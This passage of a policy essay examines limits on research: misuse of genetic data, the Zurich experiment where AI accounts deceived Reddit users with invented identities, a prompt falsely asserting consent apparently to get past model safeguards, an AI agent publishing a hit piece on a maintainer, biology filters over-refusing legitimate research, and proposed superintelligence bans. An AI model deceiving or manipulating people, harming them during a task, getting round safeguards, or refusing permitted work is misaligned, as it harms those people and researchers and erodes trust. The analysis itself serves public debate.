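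Good research can also supply material for such claims. In April 2026, a Harvard team reported on ancient DNA from 15,836 people in western Eurasia. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) reports that the study found variants that predict cognitive test scores today had become more common there over 10,000 years. It also reports that proponents of race science now cite ancient DNA. The study compared people in one region at different times, so it cannot show that they differ from people elsewhere. Because it did not compare races, only a broader veto would have covered it, and that would have stopped a major study of human evolution.

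Having to write a paper is also less of a safeguard than it used to be. In August 2026, a journal asked Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, to review a manuscript that claimed to use brain scans she had put online. *When open data are misused* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the manuscript described the data incorrectly and that some of its references did not support its claims. The journal rejected it, but Bishop found two published papers by the same authors that also claimed to use open brain data. She noticed the errors quickly because she knew the dataset. AI can write plausible manuscripts much faster than editors can find reviewers who know the data that well.

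Publishing more papers can mislead people even if each paper is only slightly biased. Suppose three papers analyze the same children, and each seems to have a likelihood ratio of 2. Together they provide little more evidence than one paper, so someone who thought a hypothesis was 10% likely should now think it is about 18% likely. If they treat the papers as three independent findings, they will reach 47%.

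AI also affects how people read such research. McIntire found that ChatGPT and Grok sometimes cited the group's papers when people asked about race and intelligence. But people could also learn from a model that three papers share one dataset, or that a ranking of ethnic groups by IQ included only 17 Pacific Islanders and 24 Vietnamese children. Answers like that would lead people to weigh the evidence more fairly, which would weaken Kitcher's case for restraint. The case will become stronger if models repeat whatever looks like a scientific paper.

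Control over private data should last longer than control over analysis or writing, because even a very capable model cannot work out the test scores and genes of 11,000 particular children. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) reminds scientists not to put restricted data into public AI tools. It also bars them from sharing models trained on that data, which outsiders might use to recover some of it.

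The most promising approach is to keep the records on the data holder's own computers, as All of Us does with its online workspace, and let approved scientists work there. Pesta could not have continued his work at home under that system, and the data holder could compare the analyses scientists ran with what they had promised to study. AI could do much of the checking that NIH has lacked the staff for. The mismatch in Pesta's 2019 paper would have been easy to detect, because the paper was about race and did not address the sex differences he had asked to study. But this approach works only for data that has not yet leaked, and Pesta could not tell his university's investigators for certain whether his collaborator had kept a copy.

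## AI experiments on people who have not consented

In November 2024, researchers linked to the University of Zurich began testing how well AI can change people's minds outside a laboratory. They tested it on people who post on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit. Unlike the families whose children's DNA ended up in race science, these people had not agreed to take part in research. For four months, AI accounts argued with them under false identities. Critics objected to the researchers' methods, but few objected to the question they were studying.

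### Arguments from invented people

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta", which gives researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's short write-up, describes roughly this procedure:

1. The team randomly assigned each new post to one of three groups. In the first, the AI saw only the post. In the second, it also got a guess at the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the author's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the team used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.
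2. The AI wrote 16 replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
3. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content.
4. An account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

The check did not stop one account from claiming to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another from claiming to work at a domestic violence shelter, or a third from writing "as a Black man" against Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. In all, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

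| Who wrote the comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with guesses about the person | 18% |
| AI with the post only | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

These figures probably overstate the AI's advantage. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because it dropped posts that were later missing from the forum. If the dropped posts earned no deltas, the AI's average rate would fall from about 15% to under 7%. The human figure also includes people who quickly wrote a single sentence, while the AI submitted the best of 16 drafts. But when the team ranked the AI against individual users, its two more successful versions did better than at least 96% of the forum's experienced debaters.

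A more serious weakness is that the AI could invent a life story whenever one would help, so the study cannot separate the effect of good arguments from that of false testimony, which an honest person could not have used. Nobody checked whether people still held their new opinions a week later. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’*, add that the team did not control for other bots, so some of the users the AI seemed to persuade may also have been AI. Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no measurable difference.

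### Advice that nobody had to follow

In April 2024, the team asked an ethics committee at the university to review four planned studies on whether AI could reduce political polarization (Research Live, *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The university told 404 Media that this advice was not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

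The researchers told participants nothing about the study and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. According to Alpert and Adams, they also began personalizing the replies without going back to the committee. Their write-up nevertheless says the committee approved the study. One of their prompts told the AI, which had no way to check, that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". Alpert and Adams think this claim was meant to get around the models' safety restrictions.

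The forum's volunteer moderators made the experiment public on April 26, 2025. They complained to the university and asked it to block publication. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university replied that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, though it had formally warned the lead researcher. Within days, Reddit's chief lawyer announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the team, and the university said the researchers had decided not to publish. The researchers also apologized. Reddit itself had removed 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers disclosed.

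It is still unclear who was responsible. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that, according to the university, the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. If so, even a binding decision by the committee might have done little to constrain the researcher. The committee has since promised stricter reviews and said it will coordinate with online communities before experiments.

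So the only veto that took effect came at publication, after the accounts had finished deceiving people. The researchers did not publish their paper, but Retraction Watch kept a copy of their write-up online, so anyone can still read the main results.

### Consent and its exceptions

Research ethics review requires an independent board to approve certain studies on people before they begin. The modern American system grew out of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis for 40 years without telling them their diagnosis or properly treating them. After the press exposed the study in 1972, Congress ordered a system of review boards. Each board needs at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and no university official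 can overrule a rejection.

The board's main concern is usually informed consent. People must learn what the study is for, what will happen to them and what the risks are, and then agree freely. They must also be able to leave. But there are exceptions. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst describes what she would check before letting researchers go without consent:

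- The risk is no greater than people face in daily life.
- No other scientific method can answer the question.
- The knowledge is worth it.
- The researchers tell people as soon as possible, explain why they did not ask, and let them withdraw their data. This is called debriefing.

The Zurich study does not clearly meet most of the conditions on this list. Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably took it out of the low-risk category, because people do not normally share traumatic events in everyday life. Other methods were also available. OpenAI had measured its models' persuasiveness by asking recruited testers to judge arguments, using a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum. Other researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people who had agreed to take part. The Zurich team had a point about realism, since volunteers who know they are in a study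 may behave differently, but that alone does not make the other evidence worthless. Forum members also learned about the experiment from the moderators, not from the researchers who ran it.

Review boards sometimes allow deception. Researchers who study fake news may tell participants that the study is about news in general, because people who expect false stories read more suspiciously. Those participants still know that they are in a study. The Zurich team could similarly have asked for volunteers who agreed that some of their opponents over a few months would be AI, without telling them which accounts. US rules exempt some harmless experiments on adults from full review if the participants agree in advance to be misled.

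American boards have power mostly because institutions depend on federal money. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins, the government suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. Few university presidents would risk that for one experiment. Many journals also ask for proof of approval, though this works less well for online research. According to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* (2025), a 2021 review of studies using Reddit data found that only 13.9% mentioned ethics review.

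### Facebook's experiment on moods

Facebook had run a much larger experiment in January 2012. For a week, it altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, showing some fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer negative ones. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote. The company published the results in 2014 with one researcher each from Cornell University and the University of California, San Francisco, as evidence that emotions spread through social networks.

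Facebook's experiment in changing users' moods had a tiny effect, but many people were furious that the company had tried. According to the article, users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy, but that policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell's review board had decided that it did not need to review the work, because Facebook ran the experiment and Cornell's researcher saw only the results. The journal later published an expression of concern, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the federal rules on human research.

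Alpert and Adams consider the Zurich study worse than Facebook's because its manipulation was more personal and more political. The Zurich researchers also lied to people, whereas Facebook only hid some true posts. But Facebook's study affected hundreds of times as many people, including some who may have been depressed, and people who post on r/changemyview are at least asking to have their minds changed.

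### Which experiments the law covers

The main US rules are known as the Common Rule because many federal agencies share them. They define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A study counts as research on human subjects if an investigator gets information about living people by interacting with them or changing their environment, or uses private information that identifies them. The Zurich experiment would clearly meet both definitions. But the Common Rule applies only to research that one of these agencies funds or conducts. Many universities follow it for their other research too.

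An ordinary product test therefore falls outside the rules because the company pays for it and because it aims to improve a product, not to produce general knowledge. Oddly, the second reason makes a company that shares what it learns about people look more like a researcher than one that keeps the same results secret.

A 2002 Maryland law applies the federal rules to all research on people, whoever pays for it. In 2014, two Maryland law professors, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, asked the state's attorney general to act against Facebook and the dating site OkCupid. OkCupid had told some badly matched users that they were excellent matches. No public enforcement appears to have followed. Under the law, a company can still argue that its tests are not research.

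| Rules | What they cover | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Research on people that participating US agencies fund or conduct | Most company and private experiments |
| US drug and device rules | Clinical trials, whoever pays | Most experiments on behavior |
| Maryland's 2002 law | All research on people | Tests that do not count as research |
| Swiss Human Research Act | Research on diseases and on the human body | Most social science |
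| EU data protection law | Use of personal data | Experiments that need no personal data |
| EU AI Act | AI that interacts with people, and some manipulation | AI made only for scientific research |

The Swiss law is why the Zurich committee could only advise. The EU also has no single law requiring ethics review for social science, so review depends on national rules, universities and funders.

EU data protection law, the GDPR, applies more broadly because it covers both companies and universities. It treats data about ethnicity and political opinions as sensitive, and guesses about them probably count too. Researchers can use such data without explicit consent only if another law allows it and they protect the people concerned. The GDPR can also bind researchers outside the EU who monitor the behavior of people inside it. Switzerland has its own data protection laws, and Zurich's data protection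 commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling. She first had to work out whether to investigate the university or individuals.

Since August 2026, the AI Act has required developers to design AI systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The act also bans deceptive AI that distorts people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm, but being persuaded by an AI on Reddit would rarely meet that threshold. Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are exempt. A team like Zurich's might claim this exemption for its accounts, though perhaps not for the commercial models behind them. The exemption relies on other rules to protect the people in the research, and for social science there may be no such rules.

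### When the AI designs the study

In the Zurich experiment, people chose the question and AI wrote the comments. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), first released as "Virtuous Machines", Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues had AI agents come up with hypotheses about visual memory and mental imagery, plan the experiments, analyze the data and write the papers. For the first of three studies, the agents prepared a recruitment notice on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and 288 people signed up.

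People controlled the step that affected the participants. Explore Science, the company behind the system, got approval from an Australian ethics committee, and the agents could use only the tasks covered by that approval. Staff checked the notice and launched the study by hand, though the software could have launched it. Two researchers watched for messages from participants throughout. The agents' second and third studies reused the first study's data, even though the agents had calculated that the third needed 566 people.

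Each project cost about $114 in computing, on average, while paying the participants cost about $4,500, almost 98% of the price of an experiment that collected new data. An agent that experiments on strangers without asking avoids paying them. AI therefore makes research on people cheap mainly for those who skip consent, which is a good reason to make it harder to experiment on people without their consent.

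*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Auto-Psych that chose stimuli, built online experiments, recruited people through Prolific, analyzed their answers and planned the next round. Auto-Psych ran 18 short experiments with about 2,000 participants, who did harmless tasks such as judging which of two series of coin flips looked more random. One approval from Stanford's review board covered all the experiments, and the software added the consent form automatically.

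This arrangement is sensible because the board can approve a type of experiment once and the agents cannot leave out the consent form. But it depends on the template being correct. A template error in the coin-flip experiments stopped the software from showing the trials in random order, and an error in a consent form could spread to every experiment in the same way. Such a broad approval would also be hard to justify if the agents could choose topics like grief or voting.

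The investigator in these studies was clearly human. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that AI cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible, and that the scientists who use it must oversee it, disclose what it did and answer for the results. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik suggest that a research team could appoint an "AI guarantor" to take responsibility for the AI's part. They also warn that agents might do unethical research.

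Such duties are harder to assign when nobody intended a study. Suppose a charity's manager tells an agent to find out why donors stop giving. The agent might send two versions of a letter, one designed to make people feel guilty, and compare the replies. It cannot apply for approval on its own authority, and the manager may not know there is an experiment to approve. The simplest rule would make whoever lets an agent contact people responsible as the investigator, and require agents to stop and ask before experimenting on anyone. Developers could build the second requirement into their agents.

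### Agents that write to strangers

AI agents already contact people who never asked for it. AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gives AI agents their own computers and email accounts to see how well they handle real tasks. On Christmas Day 2025, it told them to perform random acts of kindness. One agent found the programmer Rob Pike's address and sent him a long letter of thanks, which enraged him. Willison (2025) notes in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* that the project's agents had earlier written about 300 emails to charities and journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors, and the agents had made up most of the addresses. After the complaints, the project told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email.

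In a more harmful case in February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking a volunteer by name after he rejected its code for Matplotlib, a software library he maintains. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026) reproduces his account. The agent's anonymous operator told him it was a "social experiment" to see whether AI could contribute to scientific software, and denied ordering the attack. The volunteer estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, but nobody has verified the operator's story. The operator left the agent running for six days after the article appeared, and used models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did.

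The Common Rule might not treat either case as research on human subjects, even with federal funding. It protects people about whom an investigator collects information, and these experimenters wanted to learn about their agents. The same is true of a café in Stockholm where an AI manages human staff, which its founders call a "controlled experiment" in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). The staff know their manager is an AI, so they have at least some choice, unlike Pike and the Matplotlib volunteer. Because the rule defines human subjects by what researchers learn, it does little for people whom an agent harms during an experiment about the agent.

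Continuous testing is also a problem for the definition. An agent that raises money can try a hundred wordings, send more of those that work and drop the rest, without stating a hypothesis or finishing a study. Its operator would call this marketing. But if somebody removed the names from its records, a university researcher could analyze them without the Common Rule applying, and might learn which fears make elderly people donate. The experiment's results would then be used in research without anyone having reviewed its effects on people, much as happened at Cornell.

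### Would review stop ordinary product tests?

The legal scholar Ryan Calo proposed in 2013 that companies set up review boards for experiments on their customers. Facebook introduced an internal review process after the 2014 dispute, but employees may hesitate to block a profitable test. A law could require review boards at companies to include outside members, as the Common Rule does.

Companies object that ordinary testing would become impossible. Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke wrote in 2017 that several of the largest technology companies each ran more than 10,000 online experiments a year, mostly on things like page layout. If each experiment needed weeks of review, companies would stop most of them. They would still change their products, but without measuring the effects, so harmful changes might last longer.

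In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that many people object to randomly comparing two policies even when they would accept either one for everybody. This intuition makes a rule against experiments as such more likely. Such a rule would make the same mistake, because it would restrict comparing the two policies but not imposing either one on everybody.

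A better rule would base review on what a company or its agent does to people. A test might need approval if it hides that the speaker is an AI, uses guesses about sensitive traits, or tries to change people's emotions, health or votes. A test of a new button could go ahead without full review, while the Facebook and Zurich experiments would both need one. Sorting 10,000 tests a year at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, less than two full-time jobs. But companies would sort their own tests, much as scientists judge their own projects under the July 2026 policy on dangerous pathogens, so somebody would have to audit the companies.

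Review boards would not oversee someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who is anonymous and has no institution. Platforms might catch such people by requiring labels on AI accounts and looking for unlabeled ones. Reddit caught more than half of the Zurich accounts, but the researchers reported that no user of the forum had raised concerns that AI wrote the comments. Making every user prove that they are human would catch more, but it would drive away people who will discuss rape or politics only anonymously. Platforms should not have the final say over research, because they could use it to block studies of the harm they cause.

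Hurst would have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission. She compares the moderators to a school's administrators, whom researchers must ask before working with its pupils. This requirement would have changed the outcome, because the moderators say they would have refused, Trott reports in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*. The moderators do not oppose research in general and have helped with other studies of the forum. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias likewise condemn the Zurich experiment in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but do not want experiments on technology to end.

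The moderators of an online community are not elected, and their permission cannot replace each member's own consent. Some communities would also refuse research that might embarrass them, and an extremist forum could use a veto over all research about it to avoid scrutiny. Researchers should therefore need permission for experiments that intervene in a community's discussions, but not for studies that only use its members' public posts.

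## Research questions that AI companies refuse

AI companies come closer to being able to stop a line of research than Reddit, which can remove a researcher's accounts but cannot stop anyone from studying persuasion. That is because scientists increasingly use a few companies' models to read, code and analyze data. If all those companies refuse to help with a kind of question, scientists can still pursue it with the weaker tools everyone used until recently, but they may fall behind colleagues in other fields and drop the question.

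### How a refusal works

A company can stop a question at four points:

1. Its usage policy forbids certain purposes. This restrains only customers who keep their agreements.
2. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests.
3. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that run alongside the model, check requests and answers. They can block an answer or pass the request to a less capable model.
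4. Automated systems and human reviewers look for accounts that misuse the model. OpenAI may suspend such an account and, in egregious cases, notify the police, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*.

Training and classifiers are meant to back each other up. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent check of both. An early version of OpenAI's model rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening when the classifiers were off, but it refused every one with all safeguards on. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all even without the classifiers.

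Classifiers can also react to things the user never typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company's classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory. An uploaded paper on toxins might therefore trigger a block.

### Biology at three companies

Anthropic sells its most capable model as Fable, which is open to everyone and has strict filters, and as Mythos, which is for vetted organizations. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model, Opus 5. In August, Anthropic narrowed the filter to allow most questions about health, clinical work and education. The filter continued to block questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable was still not "usable for professional biology research and drug development", according to Anthropic's *Improving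 Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Anthropic uses the blood pressure drug captopril to show why it is hard to decide which research questions an AI should refuse. To develop the drug, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A request for an AI's help with the same work today could come from a drug company or a poisoner.

| Company | What most users get | What approved users get | Who can apply |
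|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with everyday biology, and a weaker model for most dual-use research | Mythos and other models with more permissive biology filters | Life science organizations, through a verification program |
| OpenAI | Standard models with cautious biology safeguards | Wider use of those models, or GPT-Rosalind, a specialized life sciences model | Organizations with a suitable research purpose |
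| Google | Models under a general policy against dangerous uses | Possible exceptions for science and education | The policy sets out no procedure |

The entry for Google reflects its prohibited-use policy as revised in December 2024. OpenAI's process is much more detailed. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to describe research that fits their institution's mission. The institution needs a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person to oversee access. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. A large university can meet these conditions fairly easily, but a small laboratory may struggle, and an amateur has no institution to apply on her behalf.

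OpenAI has tried to reduce one barrier by offering some university laboratories sponsored access to its specialized model (OpenAI, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, October 2026). Anthropic normally requires Mythos users to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

Security researchers face similar restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's general models "block most cyber work", but security teams can apply for one of three levels of wider access.

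### What the filters cost

Anthropic estimated that its August update cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. If people kept asking the same mix of questions, at least that share of the earlier blocks was unnecessary by the company's later standard. Anthropic knew the first filter was too broad, but released the model with it because the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months.

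The filters seem to have little effect on scientific work as a whole. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The two are the same underlying model, so the filters account for the difference. But the effect varies widely by field, and a virologist may see a refusal every day while an astronomer may never see one.

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Fable's release drew a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouted questions. OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The most useful figure would be how many of working biologists' questions each company's filters block, but none of the companies appears to publish it.

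### What the filters prevent

Anthropic's assessments suggest that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. The company also cites US intelligence reports that several states probably have biological weapons programs. Filters will probably hinder a state less than an individual or a small group, because a state has its own scientists. Even for novices, the evidence that AI helps is much stronger for computer-based tasks than for laboratory work.

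Filters stop most attempts to get dangerous answers. In early 2025, Anthropic researchers tested classifiers on an older Claude model against thousands of attempts to bypass its safeguards. The classifiers cut the success rate of these attempts from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. No test can show how many of the blocked attempts would have led to an attack.

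Even an accurate filter will mostly block innocent people, because so few users want to do harm. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 comes from someone who wants to make a weapon. A filter that catches 95% of these questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block about 1,050 harmless questions for each harmful one. If each wrong block wastes $10 of a scientist's time, catching one harmful question costs about $10,500. If one in 10,000 of the harmful questions it catches would have led to an attack, preventing an attack costs about $105 million.

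That would be a small loss compared with a pandemic, though these numbers are invented and leave out any treatments the filter delays. The calculation also depends on the blocked person giving up. It supports strict filters for the few subjects where a single success could kill very many people, but not for research whose misuse would do limited harm.

### The pause on new models

In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay in training Anthropic's next model.

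Anthropic released Fable 5 but blocked its use for almost all of biology. This time it is withholding the new models from the public. That is safer if the filters are unreliable, but historians and mathematicians have to wait because of risks in other fields. They can still use the models already on sale, so they miss only the improvement.

The pause is a moratorium that ends when Anthropic's filters meet a standard, but the company both sets that standard and judges whether the filters meet it. A public test, such as maximum rates of missed attacks and wrongly blocked questions, would let outsiders see whether the company had lifted the pause too early or was prolonging it for other reasons.

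### Who gave the companies this power?

Nobody gave AI companies a public mandate to refuse research questions, but any business may decline to provide a service it considers dangerous. Few people think a chemical supplier needs such a mandate to turn down a suspicious order. AI companies also know more than anyone else about what their models can do. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of someone using AI to build a biological weapon depends on the developers' safeguards and how they test them. Companies can act quickly, too. Anthropic revised its biology filter within about two months, whereas the review body for the US policy on dangerous pathogens missed its deadline.

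Companies may also have to pay for the harm they help cause. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that they should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability is not enough by itself. Liability also gives companies a reason to refuse too much, since victims of an attack could sue, but patients whose treatment was delayed by a model's refusal could hardly do so.

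The comparison with a chemical supplier weakens as research comes to depend on AI. A supplier controls one material, while an AI company can refuse help with reading, calculation and planning in a whole field. The people it refuses have little recourse. Anthropic invites Fable users to use a feedback button to report mistaken blocks. OpenAI can end a biologist's special access at its "sole discretion" without a refund, and its terms contain no appeal procedure. Courts are unlikely to help either, since a right to inquire would mostly bind governments.

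Researchers also have difficulty knowing in advance which questions an AI will refuse. Anthropic publishes broad categories, but a virologist who reads that Fable may block "a large fraction of queries we consider dual-use" cannot tell whether it will block hers. A description this vague would fail Heather Douglas's test for a defensible ban. But a complete list would be an attention hazard, because it would draw attention to dangerous questions.

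A company's commercial interests can discourage refusals or encourage them. Strict filters lose a company sales, which is some evidence that it believes in the danger. But Anthropic also has its own biology laboratory and drug program, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports results obtained partly with Mythos, and the company published them while its most capable model blocked such research for outsiders. Biologists might reasonably hesitate to show their plans to a company that could become a competitor. Fable also blocks some questions about developing advanced AI, and the people it refuses may be building a rival product.

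The November pause does not seem to have worried investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. This makes the pause weaker evidence that the company made a sacrifice, though it doesn't show that the motive was commercial.

Competition between AI companies helps some people who are wrongly refused. If three companies each wrongly refuse 30% of a biologist's questions, independently of one another, all three will refuse only about 3%. But if each company's filter misses 5% of dangerous questions, there is a 14% chance that at least one company will answer a given dangerous question. Shared rules would make it harder to get answers to dangerous questions, but a biologist wrongly refused under those rules by one company would be refused by the others too.

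### Audits, appeals and licenses

Publishing more precise rules would be the easiest remedy. A company could give examples of allowed and blocked questions in each field, leaving out the most sensitive ones, and let an independent auditor see the full rules.

Outside audits already happen, and SecureBio's results show that they can lead to changes before a model's release, but they are still uneven. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks, although it let outsiders examine a near-final version for some other risks. Anthropic has since given evaluators, including SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson. Auditors mostly look for dangerous answers that get through, so companies should also ask them to measure how often filters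 block legitimate research. Auditors could have biologists review a sample of blocked questions, with the users' consent.

Someone outside the company needs to decide appeals. A small panel of biologists and security experts could review refusals to grant vetted access within, say, a month and publish a summary of its reasons. Reviewing every blocked question would be impractical, but one successful appeal could secure access for a whole laboratory. Companies could jointly fund the panel, as long as others helped choose its members.

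A government could go further and license laboratories to use AI for certain dual-use research, much as it licenses work with radioactive material, and require companies to honor the licenses. Scientists would apply once, under rules that elected officials had approved, and could challenge a refusal in court. In the United States, a law requiring companies to refuse certain questions might violate the First Amendment, but a license that only widened access would be easier to defend. Licensing could still be slow, and a government hostile to a subject could withhold licenses from the people who study it.

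Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei has asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license. Such testing would give the public more assurance that filters work. It would not determine who deserves an exception, so scientists would still need a way to appeal.

### What a few months' lag is worth

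All these safeguards require the company to run the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model cannot watch how people use their copies or make the copies keep refusing. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a refusal usually only delays access to an ability. Open-weight models can already answer many easier questions, so refusing those may cause no delay.

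Each extra month before open-weight models catch up with closed ones is worth a lot if governments are finishing a defense, and much less if nobody is working on one. Suppose a closed model gained a dangerous ability in biology in November 2026, when the White House issued its rules on DNA screening. With a lag of six months, open-weight models would have the same ability in May 2027, five months before the rules apply in full. With a lag of a year, they would have it about a month after the rules took full effect, though the rules would still not cover private buyers.

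Developers of open-weight models can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute found that this made it much harder, though not impossible, to teach a small model the missing biology later. Such a model might be less useful to virologists, but its developer would not have to monitor how people use it.

Overly broad filters can weaken the protection they are meant to give. A biologist whose harmless questions keep getting blocked has a good reason to switch to an open-weight model on her own computer. If many scientists do so, developers will have more customers for open models that are good at biology, and AI companies will see less of the research they hoped to monitor.

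## Proposed bans on research into more capable AI

An AI company's filters limit what people can do with a model, but offer little protection if people lose control of the model itself. Some researchers think this could happen with AI far more capable than today's, and they want governments to stop anyone from building it. They want people to stop researching how to make AI more capable, at least for now.

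### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a short call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It uses that word for AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. According to Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, governments should not lift the ban before there is:

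- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

The signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders among roughly the first 50,000 signers. The total later passed 71,000.

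The signers did not say who would decide whether scientists agree, and the researchers who know the most about AI often work for companies that want to build more capable systems. As with mirror life, scientists would have to agree about something nobody has made, but with AI they can at least test methods of control on weaker models.

The second condition, public approval, is unusual. Nobody asked the public to approve the end of the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, although the Cambridge review board came close. Requiring public approval makes sense if even safe superintelligence would change everyone's life.

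The statement does not specify which work should stop. Nobody knows which experiment would lead to superintelligence, so a ban would need a limit that inspectors can check well before anyone reaches it.

### Counting chips

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and a limit on the number of arithmetic operations a developer can use to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

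| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers submit their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from exceptions such as some medical or self-driving systems |

Developers also could not use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People could keep using existing models.

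To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster would therefore find it hard to break the main rule. At the declared facilities, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

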